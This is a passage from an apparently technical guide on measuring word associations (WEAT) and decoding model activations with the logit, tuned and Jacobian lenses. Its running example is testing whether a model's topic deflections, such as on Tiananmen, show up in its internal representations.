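The psychology benchmark that counts an effect size of 0.8 as large doesn't carry over to WEAT. WEAT's d can never exceed 2, because the standard deviation in the denominator covers both target sets together and so grows as the sets move apart. The overall size of the cosines doesn't affect d either. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, the gap would be 0.0008 instead of 0.08, but d would still be 1.79 and the p-value would not change.

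With one word in each target set, the size of d doesn't depend on the vectors at all. Call the two scores s₁ and s₂. Their mean is halfway between them, so each is |s₁ − s₂|/2 away from it, and that distance is the standard deviation. Therefore

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂|/2) = +2 or −2

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves this result. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, in which case d is always 1.41 or −1.41. Either way, only the sign of d is informative. A comparison of "Tiananmen" with "Kent State" is a test of this kind, so its "very large" effect would be the same size whichever two words were compared.

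Even the sign of an association can depend on the choice of attribute words. In the vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". With two target words, the test's p-value can only be 0 or 0.5, so the p of 0 they report for each result does not support their claim that both are highly significant. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust a result based on one pair of attribute words.

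The effect size also doesn't show where a gap comes from. Subtracting 0.10 from every score in the table leaves d at 1.79, but makes "Tiananmen" equally close to both lists and the other three names closer to "open" and "public". It would then be false to say that the model "associates Chinese protests with censorship". A later version of the test, the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), addresses this by also reporting each target set's own effect size and its association with each attribute set separately. Anyone can do the same by printing the four average cosines next to d.

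A broader objection is that averaging hides how much the individual cosines vary. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) illustrate this by simulating cosines for 16 target words and 16 attribute words, all drawn at random from one distribution so that there was no real association. They picked out an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. In a plot of its individual cosines, the two target sets overlapped almost completely. The interval for the estimated difference between them ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute set and included zero for the other.

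They report that about 38 percent of such random samples had effects at least this large, which would seriously undermine WEAT, but the numbers they give imply a share below 1 percent. The simulation shows that d can make a small, scattered difference look like a wide separation. Because of this discrepancy, it does not show that the permutation test often produces false positives.

They instead fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to the individual cosines, estimating an average for each target word and each group at the same time. They also added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of words about ordinary human activities. In the religion word lists, stereotypes about a religion were not systematically closer to that religion's words than stereotypes about other religions were. For math and arts words in vectors trained on Reddit, they found no systematic differences. Many of the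 uncertainty intervals were wide because the word lists were short.

Control lists are at least as useful for comparing topics. "Tiananmen" may be closer than "Kent" to "banned" only because it is closer to political words in general. A third attribute list with words such as "minister", "treaty" and "election" would show whether this is the case.

### Random seeds, scoring rules and word lists

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change a word's nearest neighbors a great deal. Association scores average many cosines, so they could be more stable. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* by training word2vec and GloVe on three collections of text, with 32 random seeds for each combination. They scored thousands of words for gender association, using 23 gendered word pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and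 three scoring rules. The rules were the difference in cosines, as in WEAT; the dot product with the difference between the two gender vectors; and the balance of male- and female-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbors.

Scores were mostly consistent across seeds, with agreement above 0.6 for most words on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one set of vectors, agreement fell below 0.5 for only 0.01 percent of 10,000 common words, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words. Words chosen to represent the same concept also tended to give consistent scores, but this depended on the text. The words for "math" gave consistent scores in vectors from a science forum but not in vectors from a history forum.

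Agreement between the three scoring rules was poor for most words, although across all words their scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. The rules apparently rank words in roughly the same order but differ in how a single word's score changes from one gender pair to another. This difference matters for a topic comparison, which depends on a few words rather than the ranking of a whole vocabulary. The training algorithm accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how well the rules agreed.

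Du and colleagues tested scores for single words, not WEAT's d. They always retrained on the same documents, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary with a different sample of text.

The choice of words can matter more than the random seed. For *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, often without checking whether they suited the new text. One list for "unpleasant" included "cancer", "jail" and "poverty", which may be more common in texts about some groups for reasons other than prejudice. A list for "domestic work" included "mom", so any test of whether women are associated with domestic work would be partly circular. The lists of Black and white surnames from one source both included "Harris" and "Robinson", and the two lists were barely distinguishable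 by their vectors.

To see how much this affects conclusions, they compared six published lists of female words with a set of unpleasant words, using vectors trained on online book reviews. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography. Whether women appeared more negatively in one genre than in the other therefore depended on which list the researcher used.

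A word list for "politically sensitive" can have the same problem. It could easily include "massacre", "protest" and "crackdown", which describe what happened in Tiananmen Square and so would probably be close to "Tiananmen" even in a model that answered every question about it. Words about restrictions on speech, such as "forbidden" and "redacted", are better, but articles about Chinese censorship often mention Tiananmen, so the association would still partly reflect what people have written on the subject.

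### The frequency confound

A word that is rare in the training text and a common one can have different association scores even if people use them in the same way. This is partly because cosine similarity divides by vector length. Ethayarajh and colleagues show how this works for word2vec and GloVe, where more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a target word occurs equally often with two attribute words, after adjusting for their overall frequencies. In an idealized model that fits its training data perfectly, the target's dot products with the two words are equal. Say both are 6, the target's vector has length 3, and the vectors of the more common and rarer attribute words have lengths 5 and 4. The cosines are then 6/15 = 0.40 and 6/12 = 0.50, so the target seems closer to the rarer word. The test gives a neutral result only if the two attribute words are equally common.

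This is easy to arrange for "man" and "woman" but not for "censored" and "public". The proof doesn't extend directly to language models, which learn their vectors differently. But research on glitch tokens found that the length of a token's input vector can also depend on how often the token occurs in training, so frequency is still a plausible confound.

The clearest example is *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, by van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, which used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from everywhere, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran a WEAT on each copy to measure whether Black names were closer to unpleasant words than white names were, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

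The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with residents' average results on the Implicit Association Test for race, and the relationship survived controls for poverty, education, population and region. This looks like good evidence that the vectors had picked up local prejudice. But the link almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to white names:

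| Measure for the area | No controls | Standard controls | Name frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant. Three of the five relationships also had the wrong sign to begin with, since areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores.

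Van Loon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how these programs arrange words. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and the vectors tend to group words of similar frequency, so rare names end up nearer to negative words. In areas where fewer Black people live, Black names appear less often on Twitter, so those areas get higher anti-Black scores whatever their residents think.

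The explanation fits the data well for implicit bias. It is weaker for segregation, where the estimate shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12. That estimate is no longer significant, but the true value may still differ from zero. A more direct test would be to remove tweets until the names were equally common everywhere and then repeat the analysis.

The same problem could affect a topic comparison. If a Chinese developer removed most documents about the Tiananmen protests from its training data, the protests' name would be rarer in that data than the names of comparable American events. Its vectors might then be closer to those of other rare words, including some on the censorship list, even if the model had not learned that the topic was forbidden.

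### From association to behavior

Even a well-made association score measures vectors, not behavior. Bias researchers call measures of vectors intrinsic and measures of behavior extrinsic. For years, many of them assumed that reducing intrinsic bias would reduce extrinsic bias.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made versions of word2vec and fastText vectors with more or less gender bias, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving certain words' vectors closer together or farther apart after training. They then trained other programs using each version. One program did coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured how much worse it did when a sentence went against a stereotype, such as "she" referring to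 a farmer. Other programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship, across hundreds of trained models, between WEAT scores and bias in coreference resolution or hate-speech detection. For coreference, the scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the models used word2vec, but none when they used fastText. For bias against migrants in Spanish hate-speech detection, there was no positive correlation overall, and the correlation was negative in some conditions. The researchers advise developers to measure bias in the application itself.

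Part of the problem was that the standard WEAT lists cover subjects such as math and the arts, whereas the coreference task concerns occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT words from the task's own sentences. The correlation between WEAT scores and coreference bias rose from close to zero with the standard lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, even matched lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33, perhaps because whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than the words in it.

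The high correlations are evidence that these vectors affected behavior, since the researchers altered the vectors and the coreference programs' behavior changed. But this intervention is also a reason not to expect such high correlations from an ordinary WEAT. The researchers moved the same kinds of words that they then measured, while two topics in a finished model differ in many ways at once. Even when WEAT was 0, the coreference program did about 10 points worse on sentences that went against stereotypes, so a neutral score does not rule out a difference in treatment.

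### Tests for modern language models

Researchers have adapted WEAT for modern models, whose activations for a word change with the sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the same formula to vectors for whole sentences. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) calculates effect sizes for the same words in many contexts and combines them in a weighted average. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak credit CEAT with looking at how the effect varies between contexts, but object that both tests still compare averages and end with a single number.

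Both also inherit d's insensitivity to scale. In a layer where all cosines are between 0.98 and 0.99 because a few entries dominate the vectors, a difference of 0.001 between two topics could still produce a d of 1.8.

Results on whether such scores predict behavior are mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models after training them to guess people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the models' gender bias on that task, while some other intrinsic measures did less well. Five models are too few to settle the question. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a different intrinsic measure, which had tracked bias in behavior when both were calculated from the same dataset. Recalculating the measure on another dataset left almost no relationship (r² = 0.025). As in Katô and Miyao's experiment, whether a measure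 works may depend on the examples used.

A more recent study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), tested eight large language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. It used 10 Chilean surnames associated with the elite, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones with no particular status. In one part, the models divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for each surname. In the other, they scored candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' qualifications stayed the same, and only the name changed.

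Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames, with differences of 7 to 62 points. All eight gave elite surnames more points than rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the association. Yet the surname made almost no difference to the models' decisions. In five models, the effect fell within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations that the study had set in advance. Gemini had the largest association, but its decisions barely changed. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which is compatible with values from about −0.6 to 0.8.

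This is strong evidence that a model can make an association without acting on it, but much weaker evidence about whether larger associations lead to larger effects, because there were hardly any effects to predict. Abdullah X measured associations by asking the models, not by comparing vectors, so its results are only indirect evidence about WEAT. Still, if what a model writes about a name doesn't predict how it treats a candidate with that name, there is little reason to assume the cosines of the name's vector would.

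### Reporting an association between a topic and a list of words

WEAT has a better record at describing text than at predicting what a program will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues criticize it but still recommend it for studying bias in human writing, and the correlation of 0.90 with women's share of occupations supports that use. The Twitter study shows that even descriptions need a check on word frequency, particularly when they compare different collections of text. When a language model's training data is undisclosed, a topic's association with censorship words may be a useful clue to what that data contains.

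A careful report of such a result would specify the vectors, the words and the size of the difference. For example, an investigator might report that in layer 20 of a model, the average association with eight censorship words was 0.08 higher for 12 Chinese protest events than for 12 American ones. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.04 to 0.12. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of events, so the investigator should also resample the attribute words and report how much wider the interval becomes. Giving the difference in cosine units avoids the problems with d.

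Before reporting any difference, the investigator should repeat the test with several attribute lists, ideally written by people who have not seen the results. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing alternative lists and publishing all the words and the reasons for choosing them. If a difference appears with one list of censorship words but disappears with two others, it comes from the choice of words in that list.

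Word frequency needs a similar check. If the training data is public, the investigator can count how often each name and attribute word occurs and choose words that match. Otherwise, counts from a large public text collection are a rough substitute. It also helps to run the test a thousand times with random attribute words that match the real ones in frequency. If a tenth of these random lists separate the topics as well as the censorship words do, the association isn't specific to censorship. If a developer has released several training runs that differ only in random seed, the test should give the same sign in most of them before anyone treats the result as typical of that kind of training.

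These checks make an association more credible, but they don't show that it is related to the deflection. A first step is to compute the association for many topics, perhaps 30, and compare it with how often the model deflects questions on each. If the model doesn't deflect more often on topics with high scores, the association is unlikely to explain the deflection. If it does, the association could still be a by-product, because the model's training text may mention censorship more often alongside the same topics that its developer later trained it to avoid.

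## The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens by applying the model's own final step, the calculation that would choose the next token if the model stopped at that layer. This makes a lens more closely tied to the model's behavior than cosine similarity with words the investigator picked. If an activation halfway through the model on a Tiananmen question decodes to "Sorry", the model may well be about to refuse. But lenses also return words that have no bearing on the answer, and they can miss the part of the computation that produces a refusal.

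### Decoding an unfinished activation

The simplest lens readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The investigator runs the model on a prompt and saves the residual stream at one layer and token position. They then apply the model's final normalization and unembedding to that vector, as if it came from the last layer, and read the top tokens.

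If h is the saved activation and W is the unembedding, the model's real logits are

logits = Norm(h + everything the later layers add) × W

and the logit lens computes

lens logits = Norm(h) × W

The lens therefore ignores everything the later layers add. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early layers often decoded to nonsense, the next ones to words of roughly the right kind, and later ones to better guesses. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at some layers was "oreceptor", but the model's final guess was "oregressive". By the middle layers, the range of likely next tokens was usually much narrower.

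This works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

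One of the post's examples shows that a lens can miss information the model has. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. Since the model copied the word, it must have kept it somewhere, most likely at the position of the first "plasma", where the lens still ranked it fairly high in later layers. An investigator who looked only at the final position would have concluded that the model had not yet represented the word.

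### Failures by model and layer

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails on several other models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. If the lens returns "massacre" at the word "massacre" in such a model, it may only be repeating the prompt.

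Results vary among newer models too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the lens puts a probability of nearly 1 on a single token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the smaller Gemma 2 2B on five kinds of simple completion, such as arithmetic and capital cities. The lens never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to 15 of the model's 26, and its accuracy rose sharply only between layers 18 and 24.

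Even where the logit lens returns sensible words, it systematically favors some tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's lens probability over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For distributions p and q, this is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log₂(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is 0 when the distributions match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that the lens gave the tokens the model tends to write, on a geometric average, between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their proper probability. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family with very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token that the lens favors on every prompt can easily look meaningful to someone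 who has read only one.

### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a replacement, learns an adjustment for each layer:

tuned lens logits = Norm(A × h + b) × W

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average. The researchers call A and b the layer's translator. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training chooses the translator that minimizes

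the average, over many tokens of text, of KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged, so the tuned lens starts as a logit lens, and 250 training steps are enough to train it. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than human labels, so training doesn't reward it for predicting the text better than the model does.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its predictions were closer to the final output in every model family tested. It also gave readable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. But it doesn't improve on the logit lens for every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the activations that language models compute for pieces of an image, using four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage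 points in one pairing and did worse in the other three.

The two lenses can also give different results for the same layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens but are a minority under the logit lens. The common tokens could come from the tuned lens's translator, so this result doesn't establish that models begin by guessing common words. If an early activation holds little information about the next token, the translator minimizes the KL divergence by outputting the model's average distribution, which common tokens dominate.

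### Ablating the directions that the tuned lens uses

A trained readout may rely on patterns in the activations that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with two experiments on small Pythia models.

They first searched for the directions that matter most to the tuned lens. Their method finds the direction whose removal changes the lens's output the most, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f as

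influence = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v removed))

They removed a direction v by mean ablation, which replaces each activation's value along v with the dataset average. If the values all lie between 98 and 102, this changes each of them by about 2 at most. Setting them to zero would change them by about 100, and the resulting damage could make a direction that carries almost no information look important.

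The researchers then removed the same directions from the activations inside the model, at every token position, and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so sorting the directions by either effect gives nearly the same order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The match was looser for directions that hardly affected the lens, all of which still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

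The other experiment tested whether the lens and the model change in the same way. One token at a time, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a different text. They compared the resulting shift in the lens's probabilities with the shift in the model's, using a version of cosine similarity for probability distributions. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

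This is good evidence that the tuned lens depends on directions the model also uses. It is much weaker evidence about any one topic, because the influence scores are averages over 131,072 tokens of general text. Suppose a direction changes the output by 5 bits, but only on questions about Tiananmen, which supply one token in 100,000. Its average influence would be 0.00005 bits, so the search would probably miss it. The experiments also test directions rather than words, so they don't show that when the lens ranks "Sorry" first on a prompt, the part of the activation that produced that ranking also causes a refusal.

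### When the translator does the later layers' work

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can show a result at an early layer that only later layers compute. The logit lens doesn't have this problem. Suppose layer 10 represents only that a question is about Tiananmen, and layer 25 turns this into a refusal. If the training text contains enough such questions, the translator for layer 10 can learn that this topic usually ends in "Sorry", and the lens will show "Sorry" at layer 10. That reading would correctly predict the model's output but misdescribe what layer 10 represents. For a model with 4,096-entry vectors, each translator has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to learn associations like this.

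In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model passes through English on its way to an answer in another language. They avoided the tuned lens because a translator trained on the final answer would tend to erase any English along the way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. It cites the work that introduced the Jacobian lens, which the next section covers.

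The same doubt applies to claims about when information appears in a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the tuned lens reveals that factual information emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. That may be true, but we would also expect earlier readings if the translator were performing some of the later layers' computation.

If a model learned to refuse in later training, a lens trained on its base model can partly check whether a refusal in the readout comes from the translator. A translator trained on a base model that doesn't refuse has had little chance to learn that Tiananmen leads to "Sorry". If "Sorry" appears in the early layers only under a lens trained on the chat model, it probably comes from the translator. Belrose and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training a lens on LLaMA 13B and applying it, with no further training, to Vicuna 13B, a chat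 model built from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of chat conversations the two did not differ significantly.

### Components that act only through later ones

Both lenses end by multiplying a vector by the unembedding, so they show only the parts of that vector that affect the token scores. Suppose the unembedding vectors for "In" and "Sorry" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) have the same length and give the same logits, so the logit lens does not distinguish them. A later layer could still use the third entry to determine whether the model refuses. The tuned lens might show the difference, but only if it has learned what the later layers usually do with that entry.

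Real unembeddings use every entry of an activation, but a large part of the activation may have little effect on the scores. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely activations in Llama 2 70B line up with the token vectors, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100 percent. The activations scored around 20 percent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30 percent. The rest of an activation can include information about the context or the task that later layers need but the lens does not show.

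Billa roughly measured the gap by training a small neural network for each layer of Gemma 2 2B to correct the activation before decoding it. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the network could recover every answer, while the logit lens recovered 28 percent at its best layer. The model itself got only 60 percent right, so some of the network's success must come from its own training. Still, on sequences like the days of the week, the network was 91 percent accurate at layer 5, while the logit lens got nothing right until layer 18. A tuned lens produced its first correct readings two to five layers earlier than the logit lens but did not close the gap.

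The same limitation applies to a related method that breaks a logit down by component. Since the residual stream is a running sum, each token's logit is also a sum if one holds the final normalization's scale s fixed:

logit of token t = Σ (output of component c · unembedding vector of t) / s

A component's direct logit attribution is the part of an output logit that comes directly from what the component adds to the residual stream, ignoring its effects through later components. It is calculated by applying the logit lens to that component's output alone. For example, if "Sorry" has a logit of 3 and one attention head directly contributes 1.2 of that, the head's direct logit attribution is 1.2.

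A head can have a score near zero and still be essential, because its output may matter only after a later MLP transforms it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that inserting the tuned lens into the formula doesn't solve this, since a linear map can't reproduce what an MLP does. This matters for studying refusals because direct logit attribution missed an important attention head in the Chinese models discussed in a later section.

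### Steering with a lens

An investigator can also run a lens backward, by raising the score of a chosen token and converting the altered scores back into an activation. If the lens is right about what the activation represents, the model should then write about that token. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare the logit and tuned lenses with probes and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large set of learned directions that people or other models then label. The researchers tried to make four models mention ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Another model rated how coherent the responses were.

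The lenses generally did best. With edits mild enough to keep coherence within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. Probes needed much larger edits, even though they had classified texts on these topics with 100 percent accuracy. A property can therefore be decodable from a direction that works poorly for controlling behavior. All the methods did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic.

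The comparison favored the lenses, because an edit counted as successful if a particular word appeared in the output, and a lens edit raises the score of a particular word. The researchers could not perform a lens edit at all for one broader concept, writing in French. The lens edits and the autoencoder edits also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, even when both worked, which makes it harder to treat any successful edit as having found the model's representation of a topic.

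Billa found that the logit lens can predict where steering will work. Across 24 concepts, such as which continent a place is on, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, with how far an added direction could shift the model's answer. Part of the correlation is expected because both measurements concern the probability of a single next token, and for the same reason the result may not extend to evasive answers several sentences long.

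Lens patterns also vary between models. Da Silva and colleagues showed this by testing DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, on ten models. DoLa compares the final probabilities with the logit lens's probabilities at an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has risen. Its creators had tested it only on the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23 to 26 percent. Accuracy did not change for five of the other eight models and fell for three, including Qwen 2 72B, which dropped from 44 to 39 percent. DoLa assumes that the probabilities of correct answers gradually rise relative to those of incorrect ones. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer.

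Methods based on activation patching were no more dependable. Da Silva and colleagues tested two methods, task vectors and function vectors, that try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector taken from a run that included them. Across up to 36 models and 11 tasks, task vectors recovered at least 90 percent of five-example accuracy in 35 percent of cases. Function vectors did so in 20 percent of cases with default settings and in 52 percent after a search for better ones. An edit may therefore fail to change a model's treatment of a topic because it was made at the wrong layer or strength, so one failure is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

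### Does Llama 2 work in English?

The best-known dispute over a lens reading concerns multilingual models. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 percent English, a few examples of translation into Chinese and then a new word, such as the French "fleur". The correct answer was a single Chinese character, so they could use the logit lens to track its probability and that of the English "flower" across layers. Neither probability was noticeable in the first half of the model. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese character's overtook it only near the end. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2.

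Wendler and colleagues found that most of each activation had little to do with the output tokens. They therefore proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, not words, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens because of the training data. The result also looks like support for a less cautious claim that had already circulated in the press, that such models think in English and translate at the last moment. The lens gives the same reading under either account.

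Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned to activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on another prompt. In one prompt, Llama 2 7B had to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian. In the other, it had to translate a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the Italian prompt into the same layer of the Chinese prompt. The result depended on the layer:

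| Layer of the copied activation | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The activation at the last token carries the output language by layer 12 and also carries the concept from about layer 16. At these layers, the logit lens still shows no Chinese or ranks the English word above it, so it doesn't reveal that the output language is already determined.

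In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues tested whether concepts are tied to particular languages. They averaged the activations for one word in five input languages and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the original word's activations. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese more reliably than a concept taken from a single prompt. If each language had its own representation of "book", averaging should have made the translation less reliable. Averaging also improved translation in six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

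The patching results are strong evidence against separate routes for each pair of languages. They don't rule out a looser kind of English pivot, because averaging would work just as well if the model converted every language into a shared representation modeled on English. The tests also used only simple words. In a parallel study of how models recall facts, the concept and the output language entered in the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

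In topic contrasts, an English word in the readout of a Chinese question is weak evidence about where the model learned to deflect. "Forbidden" may appear because the token nearest to the concept is English, whether the model learned the deflection from English or Chinese text.

### Comparing lens readings for two topics

A lens produces a list for every layer and position, so striking words are easy to find. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) watched 13 philosophy graduate students try the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the ten who finished the exercise, nine found something that looked interesting. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:", and found "steward" ranked highly before the final layer. The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this, and a single prompt isn't enough to support one.

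A comparison of two topics should start with matched prompts that have already produced different behavior, with both read at the same layer and position. The last token before the answer is usually the best position. In a chat model, this token is part of the fixed text that opens the model's turn, so it is the same for both topics, whereas the tokens in the topic's name differ.

The investigator should then subtract the readings, pair by pair, and average the differences. Log-probabilities are better for this than raw logits, because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing in the output. In this invented example, the model deflects on topic A, and the figures are average log-probabilities from one layer:

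| Token | Topic A | Topic B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | −3.0 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Beijing | −4.2 | −9.0 | 4.8 |
| Sorry | −7.5 | −10.1 | 2.6 |

"Sensitive" is equally likely on both topics, so it can't explain the contrast, even though it would stand out to someone who read only the list for topic A. "Sorry" is about 13 times more likely on topic A, though it is far down both lists. Subtracting one topic's scores from the other's also removes any bias the lens has on both topics.

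As with neighbor lists, some differences will look meaningful by chance. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 48 layers, so there are about 2.4 million differences at each position. A permutation test like WEAT's can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. With eight pairs of topics, the investigator can arrange the labels "deflected" and "answered" within the pairs in 256 ways, keeping all the prompts on a topic together. For each arrangement, they record the largest difference across all tokens and layers. A real difference should exceed nearly all of these maximums.

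"Beijing" might pass this test just because the topics differ in subject. A useful control is to run the same comparison on a Chinese event and an American event that the model describes equally plainly. If the gap for "Sorry" is just as large for that pair, the gap is unrelated to the deflection.

The tokens to look for should come from the model's own answers. If its deflections usually start with "Sorry" or "As" and its plain answers with "In" or "The", the investigator should compare the scores for those words. Many evasions don't start with a distinctive word. A model may begin with "The" whether it describes a massacre plainly or in official language, and the readings before the first word could then match even if the model is already processing the two prompts differently. In that case, the investigator has to add the same opening words to both prompts and take the readings at the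 point where the two answers diverge.

After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output, so a higher score for "Sorry" there only shows the refusal again. A difference at an earlier layer is more informative, particularly if it appears under both lenses and with a translator trained on the base model. The investigator then knows which direction to alter, and at which layer and position, to test the prediction that removing the difference will make the model answer.

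## The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation would change what the model writes. By contrast, the logit lens ignores the later layers, and the tuned lens can show results that only those layers compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. Of the lenses, it has the best evidence that some of the words it returns name things the model uses. But the paper's experiments, and later ones on open models, found that it also returns words the model is not using for the task.

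### Averaging the effects of small changes

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one entry of an activation at layer 20 and runs the remaining layers. This changes the final vector at that token position and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions too. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the activation. Researchers compute it with backpropagation, the method used to train models, instead of changing the entries one by one.

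A Jacobian from one prompt describes only that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onward:

J = average of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(activation at t)

The lens then applies the usual last steps to an activation h, where W is the unembedding:

Jacobian lens logits = Norm(J × h) × W

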